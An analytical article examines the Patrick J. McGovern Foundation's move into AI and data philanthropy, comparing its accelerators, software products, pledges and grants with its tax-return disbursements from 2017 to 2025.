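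In July 2021 the foundation invited climate groups to apply for its next accelerator. The program would take up to 12 groups for nine months and give each up to $100,000, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Call for applications* (2021). The foundation chose ten. Rutgers (2021) announced in December that it had been chosen for a project to map which people in New Jersey face the greatest health risks from climate change. Other chosen groups planned to identify chimpanzees in camera-trap videos and to direct flood relief in Assam, India.

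With the eight earlier partners, that makes 18 named nonprofits by the end of 2022. The foundation planned two more groups for 2023. One was for human rights organisations, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Data and Society Accelerator Program* (2022), and the other was for nonprofits that wanted help with organisation-wide data governance. Even if both went ahead and were as large as the climate group, the total would be under 40. The workshops may have reached many more people, but a workshop is much less help than months of work with an engineer.

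Juech had expected this limit. "We can only work with so many organizations," she said in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Are Top of Mind*, and she thought it was more important to make tools that any nonprofit could use.

### From advice to products

Juech was listed on the foundation's 2022 tax return but not its 2023 one, so she had probably left by early 2023. She now works at Bloomberg Philanthropies, according to its page *Claudia Juech*. The foundation also renamed her program. It was already calling the technical team "Direct Data and AI Services" when it announced the ten climate groups, later used "Data Solutions", and now calls the team Products and Services.

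Mahmoud, the engineer from Cloudera, runs it. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Team* lists 23 staff, about six of whom build or manage software. Dhar is still president, but the foundation now also has a chief executive, Vivian Schiller, who once ran the American broadcaster NPR.

The team still advises nonprofits, but the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Products and Services* lists the team's own software first. JournaPilot drafts social media posts for journalists. Grant Guardian reads nonprofits' financial documents and helps foundations judge applicants' financial health.

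Program officers at nearly 200 grantmakers were using Grant Guardian by June 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025). That is many times the number of nonprofits known to have joined the accelerators, which supports Juech's point that tools can spread further than advice. But foundations use Grant Guardian mostly to learn about nonprofits, whereas the 2021 program was meant to help nonprofits understand their own data.

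## Spending and grants compared with the promises

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation spent $217 million on charity in the year to June 2017, more than in the next five and a half years combined. Its spending then fell to about 1% of its assets and stayed well below 5% until 2022. The foundation announced its new mission more than a year before it began spending at a normal rate.

The table uses figures from ProPublica. Charitable disbursements are the money a foundation pays out for charitable purposes, including grants and the cost of running its programs.

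| Period | Charitable disbursements | Assets at the end | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2017 | $217.3 million | $944.6 million | 23.0% |
| FY2018 | $11.0 million | $1,213.4 million | 0.9% |
| FY2019 | $14.1 million | $1,269.5 million | 1.1% |
| FY2020 | $28.5 million | $1,274.9 million | 2.2% |
| July–December 2020 | $20.2 million | $1,473.6 million | 1.4% in six months |
| 2021 | $43.1 million | $1,660.7 million | 2.6% |
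| 2022 | $73.7 million | $1,394.7 million | 5.3% |
| 2023 | $73.7 million | $1,476.6 million | 5.0% |
| 2024 | $73.4 million | $1,528.3 million | 4.8% |

In FY2018 and FY2019 the foundation spent less than it earned in interest and dividends, which came to more than $20 million each year. The shares in the table are only a rough guide to whether the foundation met the payout rule, because the rule uses average assets over the year. The 2022 share looks high partly because its assets fell by $266 million that year.

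### Who received the $217 million

Most of the money probably went to MIT. Impala, a site that compiles tax returns for fundraisers, lists $236 million in grants from the foundation to MIT, or 45% of all the foundation's grants on the site. Impala does not give the years of the MIT grants, but the foundation's other spending narrows them down.

The foundation disbursed only $64 million in FY2015, FY2016 and FY2018 to FY2020 combined. Even if MIT had received all of it, more than $170 million would have had to come from FY2017 or from the period after June 2020. But the later grants were too small to make up the difference. The website Grantable lists 717 grants from 2020 to 2024, all under $5 million, and MIT would have needed at least 34 of nearly that size.

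The amount also fits the McGoverns' $350 million pledge, which MIT News announced in 2000. The pledge was to end with an endowment, and its total assumed that costs would rise 4% a year. At that rate, the last yearly gift would be about $10.5 million and the endowment about $211 million. The foundation may have paid for the endowment three years early.

However, the brain institute's report for the same year, MIT's *McGovern Institute for Brain Research*, does not mention such a payment. The institute reported a little over $21 million in cash gifts and $23 million in new pledges, mostly from another couple. MIT may have recorded the foundation's money centrally, or the institute may have counted only new fundraising. Also, a US private foundation generally may not pay its donor's legally binding pledges, so if the money was for the institute, either the promise was not binding or this was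 a new gift that replaced it.

So the evidence that MIT was the recipient is good, but the evidence that the money was for brain research is weaker.

### Totals that include the 2017 payment

In autumn 2020 the foundation said it had awarded more than $280 million since 2015. That figure almost certainly came from its charitable disbursements for FY2015 to FY2020, which total $281.8 million but include running costs as well as grants. The foundation disbursed about 77% of the total in FY2017 alone, before it had backed its first AI prize.

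The foundation did not present the $280 million as AI grants, but later accounts were less precise. The foundation's grants page listed a total of $411 million "since its inception", and The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the same amount in 2024 as grants for data science projects since 2017. The foundation disbursed only $264 million for all purposes from July 2017 to the end of 2023, so the Chronicle's figure must include a large part of the FY2017 payment.

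The foundation's grants database makes this hard to notice. It starts in July 2017, just after the fiscal year of the large payment ended, so someone browsing it would see mostly technology grants, alongside a total that also included the earlier money.

*McGovern Foundation Deploys $75.8M Across 149 AI-for-Good Grants* (Klein, 2026) makes the same mistake, putting the foundation's spending on "public-purpose AI" at $500 million over a decade. The foundation's disbursements from FY2015 to 2024, excluding FY2017, plus its 2025 grants come to about $424 million. That total includes running costs, pandemic relief and everything else the foundation paid for, so the amount for AI must be a good deal lower.

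### Why the foundation could spend so little

The FY2017 payment probably also explains how the foundation could legally spend so little until 2022. The payment left a very large carryover, which the foundation could use for five years.

The foundation received its endowment around the end of March 2017, so it held the money for about a quarter of that fiscal year. Its average assets for the year were therefore no more than about $290 million, and its required minimum payout was about $14 million. Subtracting that minimum from $217 million leaves a carryover of roughly $200 million.

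The foundation then needed to cover a shortfall in each later period. In FY2019, for example, its assets averaged about $1,241 million, which made its minimum spending $62 million. It spent $14 million, so it needed $48 million of carryover. By the same calculation, the shortfalls from FY2018 to 2021 total about $175 million, which the carryover could cover.

The timing also fits. US tax law generally treats a short accounting period as a separate tax year, so the half-year to December 2020 counted as one of the five carryover years, along with FY2018, FY2019, FY2020 and 2021. Any carryover left from FY2017 expired at the end of 2021, and the foundation's disbursements rose by 71% in 2022.

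Since then the foundation has distributed almost exactly what the law requires. According to Grantable, its minimums for 2022 to 2024 add up to $219.1 million, and it distributed $220.8 million. A foundation that falls short owes an initial tax, and if it still has not distributed the missing money after a period to correct the problem, it owes a further tax of 100% of what remains, according to the IRS.

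This explanation is an inference, because ProPublica's summaries leave out the carryover, which foundations calculate in the "Undistributed Income" part of Form 990-PF. It also depends on who received the money in FY2017, because a payment to MIT would count towards the minimum but one to another private foundation generally would not.

The carryover made low spending legal, but the foundation could have chosen to spend more. It had no employees in FY2018 and one in FY2019, so it may not have been ready to give away $60 million a year. But if the carryover explanation is right, the jump in 2022 is poor evidence of a growing commitment to AI, because the foundation would have had to spend about that much under any mission.

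### The promise of $60–65 million a year

When it announced its new mission, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation said it would commit $60–65 million a year to technology for good, more than double the $28.5 million it had disbursed in the previous fiscal year. The commitment was about 5% of its $1.2–1.3 billion endowment, roughly what the law would soon require it to pay out anyway.

The foundation did not reach that level in 2021, when it disbursed $43.1 million, including $37.4 million in grants, according to Granted, another site that compiles returns. It did so in 2022, a year late if the promise was meant to start in 2021, disbursing $73.7 million, including $66.2 million in grants. Its grants have stayed at about $66 million or more since.

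Grants approved in 2021 but not yet paid are unlikely to explain the gap, even if the foundation used "commit" to mean approving grants. Its FY2016 return, as reproduced by Siviq, lists $607,500 in grants paid but only $148,000 in grant expenses, because the foundation had already counted most of the money when it approved the grants the year before. If it used the same method in 2021, its expenses for that year should include new grants it had not yet paid, but they were only $46.5 million, far below $60 million. That figure might leave out grants with conditions attached, though.

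### What did the foundation double?

In January 2021 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation said it would "double" its grantmaking in data science and AI that year, with a new commitment of $40 million. It did not give the earlier figure, but doubling to $40 million implies that it was $20 million.

If the baseline was the foundation's AI and data grants in FY2020, those grants made up most of its giving before it announced the new mission. That is possible but seems high, because the foundation said it had given $25 million that year for the pandemic and "innovative applications of digital technologies" combined. That would leave at most $5 million for pandemic projects without AI or data science.

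The baseline may instead have been the six months to December 2020, when the foundation disbursed $20.2 million in total. Spending $40 million in all of 2021 would then be about the same rate, and the doubling would come only from comparing six months with twelve. The foundation could also have used calendar 2020, which its tax returns split between two accounting periods.

The foundation paid $37.4 million in grants for all purposes in 2021, slightly less than $40 million. Whatever the baseline, it could have met the pledge only by counting grants it had approved but not yet paid, or some of its own technical work.

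### What the grants of 2018–2021 paid for

The foundation disbursed about $117 million from FY2018 to the end of 2021. There seems to be no published breakdown by purpose, and grants whose amount and purpose are both easy to find make up only a few percent of the total. They show the kinds of work the foundation supported, but not how much of its money went to each.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation continued to fund neuroscience on a small scale. It lists an undated grant of $850,000 to the McGovern Institute, of which $750,000 was for the study of punishment and $100,000 was for the institute to use as it wished. The grant is less than half a percent of what MIT probably received in FY2017.

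The FY2020 figure is better evidence of when the balance changed. If $25 million of that year's $28.5 million went to the pandemic and digital technology, at most $3.5 million remained for everything else, including staff and offices. Neuroscience projects unrelated to either must already have been a minor part of the budget before the foundation dropped neuroscience from its mission statement. However, some brain researchers may have received pandemic money, and the foundation chose the categories itself.

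Several grants described as AI or data work paid for fairly ordinary software. The foundation supported the Earth Defenders Toolkit and an app for Plant-for-the-Planet, a tree-planting charity. Other grants were closer to AI research. InfluenceWatch lists $350,000 for Climate Change AI, a group that connects machine learning researchers with people working on climate change. It also lists the climate data groups CarbonPlan and Berkeley Earth among the 2021 recipients, along with UNICEF and the Committee to Protect Journalists.

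The foundation's known grants for AI ethics and access to the field include the $500,000 for the World Economic Forum's alliance and $300,000 for Black in AI, which supports Black researchers. It also gave $1.5 million to the New Venture Fund, a large intermediary that runs projects for other donors, to build up "public interest technology", meaning technology that is accountable to the public. InfluenceWatch gives no dates for the Black in AI and New Venture Fund grants, so one or both may be from after 2021. In technology education, the foundation named Code.org and AI4All as partners in January 2021 but did not say how much it would give them.

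### Two pandemic projects

The pandemic allowed the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to try out AI before it had formally adopted its new mission. In July 2020, it backed Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19 (CAIAC), an alliance led by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. UNESCO also supported CAIAC.

The organisers thought governments had plenty of data about the pandemic but no reliable way to sort it. Research groups were publishing models and analyses faster than officials could check them. CAIAC planned to combine these sources in one platform, using both human experts and AI. The technology partners included the business software company C3.ai, which sells AI applications, the satellite company Planet, and stability.ai, which later became known for its image generator.

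The plan was ambitious for a first version because its three intended uses were quite different problems. For example, tracing infections requires data on people's movements, while finding false information requires a way to judge claims when the science is changing every week. It is unclear whether any government ever used the platform. The foundation did not mention CAIAC in its mission announcement that autumn or in its list of partners the following January.

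The other project had a narrower aim and clearer results. In 2020 MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley, launched *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, a journal the foundation helped fund. Scientists were posting thousands of preprints, papers that other experts had not yet reviewed, and journalists and officials were using them immediately. The journal used AI software that sorted preprints by topic to help pick out important or doubtful ones, and it quickly published experts' reviews of them.

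That autumn its reviewers strongly criticised a widely shared preprint that claimed the coronavirus came from a laboratory, finding that its evidence did not support its claims. The journal later expanded to other infectious diseases. People wrote the reviews, and AI had only a supporting role. This was probably one reason the project worked, because the software had a limited task and experts could correct its mistakes.

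### How the grants developed from 2022 to 2025

As the budget grew, the foundation made more and larger grants. It made 113 grants in 2021, averaging about $331,000, and 168 in 2022, averaging about $394,000. At the start of 2024, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *McGovern Foundation Awards $66 Million to Advance A.I. for the Public Good* (2024) reported a new round of $66.4 million for 148 organisations.

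Most of the largest grants fit the new mission. Granted lists 16 grants of $1 million or more for 2023. Eight were explicitly for AI, mainly AI policy, education and public understanding, and went to recipients including Stanford's AI institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Another five were for data or other technology, including one for the World Resources Institute's data lab, and none of the 16 was for neuroscience.

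One of the eight AI grants was $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on the most advanced AI systems. The grant suggests that the foundation had some interest in the dangers of powerful AI, even though Dhar was publicly criticising "the existential risk crowd" around the same time. But this research also covers more immediate dangers, such as criminal misuse, and $1 million was under 2% of the year's grants.

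The three remaining large grants had no stated connection to technology. Breaktime, a Boston charity for homeless young people, received $1 million for job training and financial education. Fidelity's charitable fund and the Boston Foundation each received $1.1 million to support public charities in general.

The foundation has given Fidelity's fund $21.7 million in total, more than it has given any recipient except MIT, according to Impala. The fund also received the foundation's largest single grant of 2022, $2.3 million, according to GrantExec. Fidelity's fund mainly holds money in donor-advised accounts, from which donors recommend grants to charities later. The foundation's tax return therefore does not show which charities benefit, or whether any of them work on AI. Giving the largest grant of the year for general charity is hard to reconcile with being "exclusively committed" to AI,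 data science and society.

In 2025 the foundation made 149 grants in 13 countries, worth $75.8 million. *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) described them as an effort to help communities and public institutions build AI for real needs. The foundation supported Digital Green's AI for advising small farmers and Direct Relief's use of machine learning to predict what medical supplies people will need in a crisis. It also gave the UN's technology office money to plan centres that would help countries with less access to AI.

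These are recognisably the priorities of January 2021, when the foundation promised to help nonprofits use AI and to give civil society more influence over it. The 2025 recipients also included large, established groups such as Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation and ProPublica. The average grant was about $509,000, over 50% more than in 2021.
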